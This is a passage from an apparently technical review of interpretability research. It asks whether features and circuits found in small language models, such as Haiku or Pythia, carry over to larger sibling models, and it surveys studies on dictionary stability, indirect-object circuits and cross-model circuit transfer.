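The score also depends on how much text the researchers use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later finding that overlap between translations rises with the length of the sample. This could be an artefact, since longer texts might produce more stray activations or activate more features unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position. Or the model might build a fuller representation as it processes more context, and that representation might be less tied to one language.

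To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the last ones. Sentences are about equally long throughout a paragraph, so an artefact of length should affect both alike. The last sentences overlapped more, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Both results fit the second explanation. Anthropic asks readers to treat them as preliminary, but they strengthen the case that the score measures something about meaning. They also suggest that the gap between Haiku and the smaller model may vary with paragraph length, if a more capable model gains more from context.

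### A minimum size for shared features

An independent study used the same kind of dictionary on much smaller models. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activity that falls in language $l$, the score is the entropy

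$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one active equally often in all five scores 1.

In models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern. This pattern barely depended on the proportion of English, and it appeared even in a model that had learned no English. This makes it less likely that the middle-layer peak in Haiku comes from the mix of languages in its training data.

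The peak was missing from a model with four layers and about 68 million parameters, where all layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. But the four-layer model was also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so size may not be the cause. If there is a threshold, it is far below the size of any production model. Haiku and Opus would both be well above it, and any difference between them would be in how much they share features across languages.

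### An addition feature in citations and astronomical tables

A feature can be general in ways other than working across languages. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. The second set includes what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5.

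This feature was also active on text that contained no explicit sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, an observation period started at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The next number in the table was the end time, minute 45, which is $6 + 39$. In a list of academic citations, the feature was active on an entry for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in $1959 + 36 = 1995$.

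The graph for the *Polymer* citation contained five features from the plain arithmetic graphs, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. The researchers confirmed the connection by replacing the "6 and 9" feature with the one for "9 and 9". Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

This is good evidence that Haiku reuses one piece of arithmetic in very different settings. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the reuse as an abstraction that seems to have emerged with scale. The evidence for that is thin, because all their examples of the feature at work outside arithmetic come from Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models on addition problems and found similar but less precise families of features in the 18-layer research model, which answered 98.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 100% for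 Haiku. We don't yet know whether the smaller model's version of the feature is also active on citations and star tables. Searching the smaller model's dictionary for it would test the claim about scale more directly than any of the Haiku traces do.

Ameisen and colleagues also remark that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions than those of the 18-layer model, but this is a judgement from reading examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers a similar judgement about Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from an earlier generation. It describes Sonnet's features as multilingual, multimodal (active on images as well as text), and responsive to both concrete and abstract references to the same thing. Sonnet therefore has very general features too, but without a common score, nobody can tell whether they are more general than Haiku's.

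### Training and dictionary size as rival explanations

Haiku is larger than the 18-layer research model, and unlike that model it has been through post-training, which can itself create abstractions. Lindsey and colleagues found "harmful request" features in Haiku that are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. These features combine many narrower features for particular kinds of harmful content, which are active mainly on pretraining text. The researchers conclude that Haiku formed the general concept during fine-tuning. Some of Haiku's greater overlap could also have come from fine-tuning, or from training on more French and Chinese text.

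Haiku's dictionary was also at least three times as large as the smaller model's, and dictionary size affects how general the features look. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains why using the example of a small dictionary with features for circle, square, red, blue and green. A red circle activates two of them. A larger dictionary has room for all six combinations, so a single "red circle" feature can represent it, and the sparsity penalty favours the solution with fewer active features.

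A large enough dictionary might likewise replace the features "opposite" and "French" with "opposite in French". The overlap score would then fall even though the model had not changed. In the worked example above, suppose the dictionary split 30 of the 60 shared features into separate French and English versions. The intersection would shrink to 30, the union would grow to 150, and the score would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. That drop is about as large as the gap Anthropic reports between its two models.

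If this is right, the larger dictionary should have lowered Haiku's score, and the real gap would be wider than the measured one. Lindsey and colleagues similarly call the generalisation they detect a lower bound, because two features that are separate in the dictionary may serve the same mechanism.

The bias could also run the other way. Haiku probably represents many more concepts than the 18-layer model, and its dictionary left almost twice the reconstruction error. A dictionary that is too small for its model will tend to capture the most common features and leave the rest in the error terms, which the overlap score doesn't count. Common features are probably also the ones most widely shared between languages, so Haiku's dictionary would make the model look more abstract than it is. Researchers could test this by training dictionaries of several sizes on both models and plotting overlap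 against size. If Haiku scored higher at every size, dictionary size would be a poor explanation for its higher overlap.

The languages in the dictionary's training text also matter. Harrasse and colleagues trained their dictionaries on equal amounts of activity from all five languages because they expected a dictionary trained on unbalanced text to favour the dominant language.

### Two dictionaries for one model

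Even dictionaries of equal size, trained on the same model and text, learn different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting values. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if the features' vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means they point in the same direction). The same pair also had to result from matching the vectors that detect features and from matching the vectors that write them back.

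Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary. Many of these had a clear meaning, so they were not just noise. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

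Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds can learn different features, which limits how closely features can match between models. If 25% of the features in two sibling models had a counterpart, but two dictionaries of the same model shared only 30%, the 25% would be weak evidence that the siblings differ. The useful figure is the match between siblings relative to the match between seeds, which requires training at least two dictionaries for each model.

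This problem affects the overlap experiment on translations less, because the experiment never matches Haiku's features with those of the smaller model. Each score comes from one dictionary and two texts. A different seed could still divide each model's activity differently and change its score, and researchers can't know by how much unless they repeat the measurement with several dictionaries.

The 30% figure also varies with the training setup. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M with three seeds. They called a feature stable if it had a close match in both of the other dictionaries. About 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active per token, 56% when 128 could, and about 3% when 256 could. Their rule let several features match the same counterpart, so these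 numbers are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose. The largest CLTs for the 18-layer model and for Haiku average 88 and 235 active features per token, which is within the range that Lim and colleagues tested. Their percentages can't be applied directly to CLTs, which are a different tool and far larger, but the denser Haiku dictionary could well be less reproducible than the 18-layer model's.

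Lim and colleagues could predict from a single dictionary which features were stable. The best predictor was how close a feature's vector lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A classifier that used this and five other statistics, fitted on Pythia-70M, worked nearly as well on the larger models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.83 for a classifier fitted on that model's own data. What makes a feature reproducible therefore seems to be similar across this range of sizes. The classifier offers an easy way to set aside features that are likely to be products of the random seed when comparing models in the same family.

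### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active on any input. From this they prove that larger dictionaries should recover more of these atoms, beginning with the most common. They argue against the view that features simply become narrower with every increase in dictionary size. If that view were right, a comparison between a small model and a flagship would depend entirely on the choice of dictionaries.

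They tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. For each model they trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, then counted how many features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one.

In the Gemini model, 59.7% of the features persisted based on when they were active, and 72.6% based on the direction of their vectors. In the Nemotron model, the figures were 66.4% and 69.4%. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, but many more narrow ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method for finding the main directions in data, gave a median of about 1% and at most 15%.

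Splitting did occur, but it sometimes reversed. A feature for words beginning with "a" weakened as the dictionary grew, because features for narrower beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" covered some of the same words. In still larger dictionaries the general feature recovered. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries to keep as many features active as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, and less from dictionary size.

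These results qualify the findings on seeds but don't contradict them. Paulo and Belrose counted all the features in a dictionary, including the rare ones, while Peng and colleagues tracked the features that a small dictionary finds first. Both findings would be consistent with most dictionaries recovering a common core of features, alongside others that are less stable. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, since Lim and colleagues found that it predicts stability only weakly, with a score of 0.61 where 0.5 is chance.

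This suggests that, in a comparison between Haiku and a flagship, dictionaries of different sizes could still have similar features for broad, common concepts, such as a US state. The support is indirect because embedding models don't write text, the dictionaries had at most 131,072 features compared with 30 million for Haiku's, and each comparison was within a single model. The "during" test on Haiku, in which features became less general as the dictionary grew, suggests the opposite for CLTs of the size that Anthropic uses.

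### Comparing feature spaces across sizes

Features are harder to match between two models than within one, because models of different widths have feature vectors with different numbers of dimensions, which cannot be compared directly. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired features that were active on the same tokens. They then tested whether features that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

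They used two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the directions in each space that line up best after a linear transformation and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and correlates the two lists. RSA is stricter because it leaves less freedom to stretch one space to fit the other.

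The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was 0.195, against about 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but the low RSA score means that the detailed pattern of distances carries over only weakly. Middle layers matched best in every family. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160M.

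Groups of related features also matched. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 228 features related to time scored 0.59, against 0.05 for shuffled pairs, and 32 features related to countries scored 0.72, against 0.14. But between a Gemma 1 and a Gemma 2 model of similar size, the score for country features was not significantly different from the score for shuffled pairs.

The main weakness is that Lan and colleagues discarded most of the feature pairs. They removed pairs that were active mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs that did not share a keyword among their most active tokens, and cases in which several features matched the same one. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained (range 10% to 30%). The scores therefore describe only the parts of the two dictionaries that already agreed. They acknowledge this and claim that subspaces are similar, not the whole spaces.

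The filter on several-to-one matches is unfortunate for this question. The researchers drew the "many" side from the smaller model in each pair, so several small-model features corresponded to a single feature of the larger model. Greater abstraction in the larger model would produce this pattern, but so would a mismatch between dictionaries, and the researchers got similar results when they reversed the roles. Counting such cases in each direction, and comparing those counts with the count between two seeds of one model, would measure abstraction better than the similarity scores do.

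Researchers have since questioned measures of overall similarity. Lim and colleagues cite a 2026 reassessment in which Gröger and others found that much of the apparent convergence between models disappears after calibration, though the models' close neighbours still match. The reassessment compared representations of inputs, not features, but it is still a reason to give less weight to Lan and colleagues' high SVCCA scores.

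A newer study, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), comes closer to a controlled test of size. It introduces dictionaries in which every feature has a learned timescale, a number that controls how long its activity lasts from one token to the next. A feature for the topic of a passage needs a longer timescale than a feature for a single word. The study compares seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Every dictionary had 16,384 features with 20 active at a time.

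The median timescale rose with model size. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering by size, was 0.927 across all ten models and 0.893 within Pythia. The Pythia result is more valuable because those models were trained on the same text in the same order. One proposed explanation is that larger models have more capacity to track long contexts and so use more features for them, but the study leaves this for later work.

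Features for topics are usually more abstract than features for words, but a feature can have a long timescale without being abstract. The dictionary size is fixed at 16,384 features, which is 21 times the width of Pythia-160M but only 3.2 times the width of Pythia-12B. If a dictionary that is small for its model favours broad features, that alone could produce some of the trend.

The evidence as a whole makes it likely that features become somewhat more general as models get larger, at least from very small models up to Haiku. It isn't enough to estimate how much more general an Opus model's features would be than Haiku's.

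### How broader features would change a graph

Lindsey and colleagues mention that one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. It contributes to that graph only because it also represents the state. An Opus model might have a single Texas feature that covers law, geography and football. Its graph could still run from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but with one Texas node where Haiku has a group.

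Even within Haiku, the same steps can involve different features. Of the 27 multilingual features for the opposite of "small", only 10 appeared in the pruned graphs for all three languages, though the steps were the same each time. If translating a prompt can replace that many of the influential features in one model, we should expect at least as much difference between two models. A monitor built from a list of Haiku's features might fail on an Opus model, even if both models took the same steps.

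Predictions about interventions are more likely to be wrong. A small model might have separate features for "opposite" in English and in Chinese, so suppressing the English feature would spoil only its English answers. If a larger sibling had one shared feature, the same edit would spoil its answers in both languages. The small model's trace would still show the right steps, but it would miss this side effect and make the edit look safer than it is.

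However, the flagship doesn't necessarily have fewer features. Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries kept their broad features and added narrow ones, and a larger model might likewise have a general Texas feature alongside others for particular counties or court cases. One broad node could then replace Haiku's group on some prompts, while on others the flagship's group would be larger than Haiku's.

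The roles that features play are therefore better to carry from one model to another than the individual features. For example, a researcher with a dictionary for an Opus model would not need Haiku's features to repeat the California swap on it. Tracing the Oakland prompt in the Opus model would identify its own features for California, however broad or narrow they were.

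## Whether the same circuits appear in models of different sizes

If the steps of a circuit carry over between siblings better than individual features do, researchers who trace one behaviour in several sizes of model should find the same steps each time. Most studies of this kind use coarser units than features, building circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. Researchers then do not have to choose a dictionary, because every model has a fixed set of heads. However, one head can do several unrelated jobs, so researchers learn less about what the model computes from a list of heads than from a list of features.

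### The indirect object task

Several of these studies use variants of one sentence: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Both names occur in the sentence, so a model that repeated a name at random would often be wrong. The usual measure is how far the model favours Mary over John:

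$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI, solves the task by ruling out the repeated name and copying the other. One group of heads detects that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from John. Name-mover heads then look back from the end of the sentence for a name to copy, attend mostly to "Mary", and raise its logit.

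The evidence for each step comes from patching. Researchers run the model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is John. They then replace one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If Δ falls, the head matters for the task. Path patching makes the same swap along a single route, such as the one from the inhibition heads to the name movers, to show which heads feed into which.

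### Pythia from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Pythia is the obvious family for comparing sizes because its models share training data. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied four simple tasks over the course of the models' training. Besides IOI, the models had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, make a verb agree with its subject, and choose a pronoun that matched a person's name.

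Parts of the study cover a narrower range of model sizes than its title suggests. Tigges and colleagues tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but extracting circuits from models above 2.8 billion took too much computation. They checked the steps of the IOI algorithm only in models of 160 million parameters or more, because the 70-million model never learned the task. To find a circuit, they estimated how much each edge contributed to the task and kept the smallest set of edges that recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance.

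Components appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion, just before or as they began to solve IOI. Tigges and colleagues suggest this is because every Pythia model was trained on each pattern in the text equally often, an explanation that would hold only for models in a family that share training data.

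The algorithm also stayed the same. The researchers worked it out on the 160-million-parameter model, then tested for it in the larger ones. For each step, they measured the damage from ablating the heads that should perform it, as a fraction of the damage from ablating every head that could have fed into the same point. The larger models generally scored above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write directly to the answer. This is good evidence that they use the smaller model's method, but it doesn't show that the method is all they use, because a score of 50% leaves room for other heads to supply the rest.

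The particular heads did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model went on solving the task. As with Trott's 1-back heads, a head's location is a poor guide to its function, even within one size of model. The larger models also had duplicate-token heads in their IOI circuits, which the 160-million-parameter model lacked, so even on this easy task, tracing the small model would miss part of the larger models' circuits.

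Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six models, only the 0.9 is clearly distinguishable from chance.

Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, but the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it more slowly, at roughly the pace of the 160-million one. This hints at a change beyond the range of the circuit analysis, though the study doesn't show whether the larger models also solve the task differently. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do and which allow more solutions, may not follow the same pattern.

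### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeats the IOI analysis on GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 Small. It finds every type of component that Wang and colleagues described in the smaller model.

"Negative mover" heads work differently in the two models. In GPT-2 Small, they attend to all the names and lower their scores, perhaps as a hedge against overconfidence. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative mover attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. It contributes more to Δ than any other head. The two models therefore share an algorithm but respond differently to interventions. An engineer relying on the account of Small would expect removing this head from Medium to have a mild effect, but it would remove the largest single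 contribution to the right answer.

The study's best-known result is a 78% overlap between two tasks within GPT-2 Medium, not between the two models. The second task, Colored Objects, lists things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks, 25 were the same. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from the text. The main difference is in the step between these, where inhibition heads mark the name to ignore on IOI, while "content gatherer" heads mark the object to look for on Colored Objects.

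GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, though it always named one of the three colours given. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit work as it does on IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

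This supports the idea that some circuits are general-purpose parts, the kind most likely to recur in another model of the same family. It also shows that finding a mechanism in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it. GPT-2 Medium had a working inhibition mechanism but didn't use it properly on a task where it would have nearly doubled the score.

### Chinchilla and the methods at 70 billion parameters

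The largest model in this early work is DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from school biology to accounting. They focused on the last step, in which the model already has the right answer and must output the matching letter.

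The smaller models in this family could not have served as proxies for the flagship on multiple-choice questions. On the standard test, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%. The 7-billion model did slightly better, at 32%, when scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't convert it into a letter. Lieberum and colleagues think this skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because it is hard to learn.

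The study therefore can't compare one circuit across sizes. It tests whether the methods and the kinds of component known from small models carry over to 70 billion parameters, and mostly they did. Chinchilla has 5,200 attention heads and MLPs (80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP), and 45 of them accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct answer letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of those 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer. In an informal summary, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", though the engineering was painful.

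Some heads also had familiar roles. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it, much as name movers copy "Mary". Content gatherer heads bring information about the right answer to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues borrowed this term for heads they found in GPT-2 Medium, which is about 200 times smaller and from another company, because the role looked similar. The comparison is based on descriptions of heads doing different tasks, and nobody has tested it by intervention.

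The account of what the correct letter heads compute held up less well. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the heads look for the "Nth item" in a list, whatever its label. Performance didn't drop when they compressed the information the heads use to choose a label into three dimensions, and changing the punctuation between options made no difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the digits 1 to 4, the model did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently combine general information about position with something specific to the letters A to D. A description that fits every prompt in the original test can still give wrong predictions on slightly different ones, which is a risk when applying any account to another model.

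### Syllogisms and the smallest models

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) tested GPT-2 models on syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right answer is C. It measured how strongly each model favoured C over B. GPT-2 Small could barely do the task, and accuracy rose sharply between Small and Medium, so the researchers traced the circuit in Medium.

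The steps in this circuit resemble those for IOI. Early heads push the model towards B by repeating the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, a head in layer 11 lowers B's score, and mover heads carry C to the end. Keeping only the heads in the circuit restored Medium's full performance on syllogisms made of letters, and ablating them reduced it.

Kim and colleagues compared patching patterns in GPT-2 Small, Large (762 million parameters) and XL (1.5 billion). The suppression step and the flow of information looked similar in all three, except that one of the two patching tests gave a reversed pattern in Small. The smallest Pythia models also deviated, with erratic patterns at 70 and 160 million parameters, while the patterns at 410 million and 1 billion were compatible with GPT-2 Medium's. Two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba suppressed the repeated term at a different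 position in the sentence.

These resemblances are loose, since Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B both fall into the "compatible" group even though the first completed 99% of the letter syllogisms and the second only 30%. A researcher who used the 1B model as a proxy could therefore find the right pattern in a model that usually gets the answer wrong. It makes sense to check that a small model can do the task reliably before tracing it, since a trace of Pythia-160M would have misled anyone interested in Pythia-1B.

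The contributions of individual heads became more complex as GPT-2 grew. Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models draw on more world knowledge. GPT-2 XL scored lower than the smaller GPT-2 models on syllogisms made of letters but higher on syllogisms made of words. Even in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit alone could not restore performance on false premises such as "All people are blond", which suggests that heads outside the circuit interfere. If that explanation is right, a smaller model's circuit would still be present in the flagship but would account for less of its behaviour.

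They also traced a copy of GPT-2 Medium that other researchers had fine-tuned on argumentative texts, and its patterns were almost identical to the original's. This is mild evidence that such patterns survive post-training, although the training that turns a model into an assistant is much more extensive.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

These studies all have to decide when two circuits count as the same, and they often do so by comparing which components the circuits contain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that method. It tests five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which only one rule applies. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word.

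The researchers drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in Pythia's training text, and added a mixed control. They extracted a circuit three times on fresh examples for each model and condition, for a total of 75 circuits. Their extraction method removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the output. They compared the circuits' edges by intersection over union, the score used in the translation experiment on Haiku.

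| Pythia model | Edge overlap, two extractions on the same word band | Share of edges found in all five conditions | Accuracy on another extraction's examples, relative to its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 74% | 0.99 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 51% | 1.00 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 36% | 1.00 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 39% | 1.00 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 27% | 1.02 |

Two circuits extracted from the 1.4B model on the same kind of input had an edge overlap of only 0.39, yet each worked as well on the other's examples as on its own. Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less. But the edges unique to one band helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own (97% as much in the 1.4B model), so the lower overlap is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words by separate mechanisms.

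Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many sets of edges that can do the same job. But in models of 160 million parameters or more, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. The edges common to all five included the familiar copying mechanism of previous-token and induction heads.

To check that the procedure could detect different circuits, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two different rules. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used separate components for each rule. In those six, the procedure found circuits with a low overlap of 0.21, and the edges unique to one rule's circuit did not help on the other rule. A smaller replication on verb agreement in Pythia gave the same result as the copying task.

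Makou and colleagues compare circuits only within the same model, not across sizes. Their result still provides a baseline for comparing circuits between models in the same family, just as the match between dictionaries trained with different seeds provides one for comparing dictionaries. The circuit baseline falls as models grow.

The choice of extraction method adds to the uncertainty. On the copying task, the edges found with Tigges and colleagues' method and with this study's method overlapped by 0.60 in the 70M model and 0.28 in the 1.4B model. Circuit size also followed the number of possible connections more closely than the number of parameters. The 1B model has fewer heads than the 410M model, and its circuits averaged about 900 edges, compared with about 3,500 in the 410M model. So when a larger model has a larger circuit, the layout of the network may be part of the reason.

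Makou and colleagues also warn about how researchers check circuits. A lenient test keeps everything that a selected head writes, while a strict one keeps only the selected edges. For the edges common to all conditions, the lenient test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and 85 points in the 1.4B model. The lenient test therefore makes the circuits of larger models look much more complete than they are. They classify both earlier IOI comparisons, on Pythia and on GPT-2, as work at the level of whole heads.

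### One circuit for several mechanisms

The opposite mistake, taking two mechanisms for one, is also possible. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. But circuits extracted from each task alone scored 0.12 or below on the other task. The mixed circuit contained two mechanisms, which its high faithfulness did not reveal.

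Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, including IOI with three people instead of two and sentences in different grammatical forms. They tested 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Transfer worked in just one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in 7. Among the 21 IOI pairs, 3 transferred in both directions.

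This is compatible with the Pythia result, because Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the problem. The "IOI circuit" found in a small model may therefore cover only the sentences that researchers used. A flagship model could use the same mechanism for sentences with two people but a different one for sentences with three.

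Both groups answer the question by running a circuit on inputs other than those used to find it. Researchers can't apply this test directly from one model in a family to another, because a circuit is a set of connections in one particular network. They first have to match the parts of the two models by location, role or a learned mapping.

### Matching by location in Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested where circuits are located in two model families by ablating attention heads one at a time in three Pythia models (160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), repeated sequences and factual questions.

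The most important IOI head was at or somewhat past the middle of the three Pythia models, in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5 it was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models, so a search of the larger models based on the smallest would have started at the wrong end of the network. On factual questions, ablating every head in the first layer removed 97% of the 1.5B model's accuracy and 93% of the 7B model's, but only 36% of the 0.5B model's.

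Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in Qwen2.5 in which several heads share some components. Ablating one shared component then disables several heads at once. Venkatesh acknowledges that the design can't be isolated as the cause, because the two families also differ in their data and training.

I doubt that the first-layer heads are a circuit for these tasks in the usual sense. -- 

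Every later layer uses the first layer's output, so ablating that layer may damage the model's handling of text in general. The same layer dominated both IOI and factual questions in the two larger models, which fits general damage better than two separate circuits in one layer. Venkatesh's control ablated heads in other layers, which doesn't rule this out. The study also reports both one and eight as the number of heads that must be ablated before the 0.5B model fails on factual questions. The shift in location between sibling models is a safer finding.

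### The overlap figures for Llama 7B and 70B

The only figures that seem to cover flagship-sized models come from *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, January 2026). The paper reports that circuits in Llama models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters overlap by 0.82 on modular arithmetic, 0.74 on factual questions and 0.67 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If these numbers were sound, they would be the best available support for the proxy argument.

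They conflict with the paper's own circuit sizes. Uddin and colleagues also measure overlap by intersection over union. For modular arithmetic, they list 3,412 edges for the 7B model and 8,923 for the 70B model. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the overlap could not exceed

$$\frac{3{,}412}{8{,}923} \approx 0.38$$

which is less than half the reported 0.82. For factual questions, the listed sizes of 4,891 and 9,234 edges allow at most 0.53, against a reported 0.74. The figures could be right only if the researchers let several edges of the large model count as one edge of the small model, and they describe no such rule.

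They describe the matching in a single clause, saying that they aligned features by how strongly their activations correlate. They give no threshold for a match, no confidence intervals and no comparison with two extractions from the same model. They don't identify which versions of Llama they used, and they offer the code only on request. Their circuits also leave out attention heads, which play a large part in resolving pronouns. The overlap figures can't support an argument about flagships. If those figures are excluded, the largest siblings in these comparisons are Venkatesh's models of about 7 billion parameters.

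## Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

Comparing circuits found separately in a small model and a larger one requires a full circuit search in the larger model, which is the work a small proxy is supposed to save. A more useful test would use the small model's circuit to predict which parts of the larger model matter, then check the prediction by intervening on the larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* with a method they call DFA, which they tried mainly on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

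### From small-model scores to a large-model circuit

DFA begins with an importance score for every attention head and MLP block in the small model. Patching could supply these scores, but it takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching uses the same kind of prompt pair, one clean and one corrupted so that the answer changes, and estimates all the effects together:

$$s = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

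Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the logit difference between the two answers. A single derivative can give a poor estimate if the effect is nonlinear, so the variant that gave the strongest transfer averages the derivative over several inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts.

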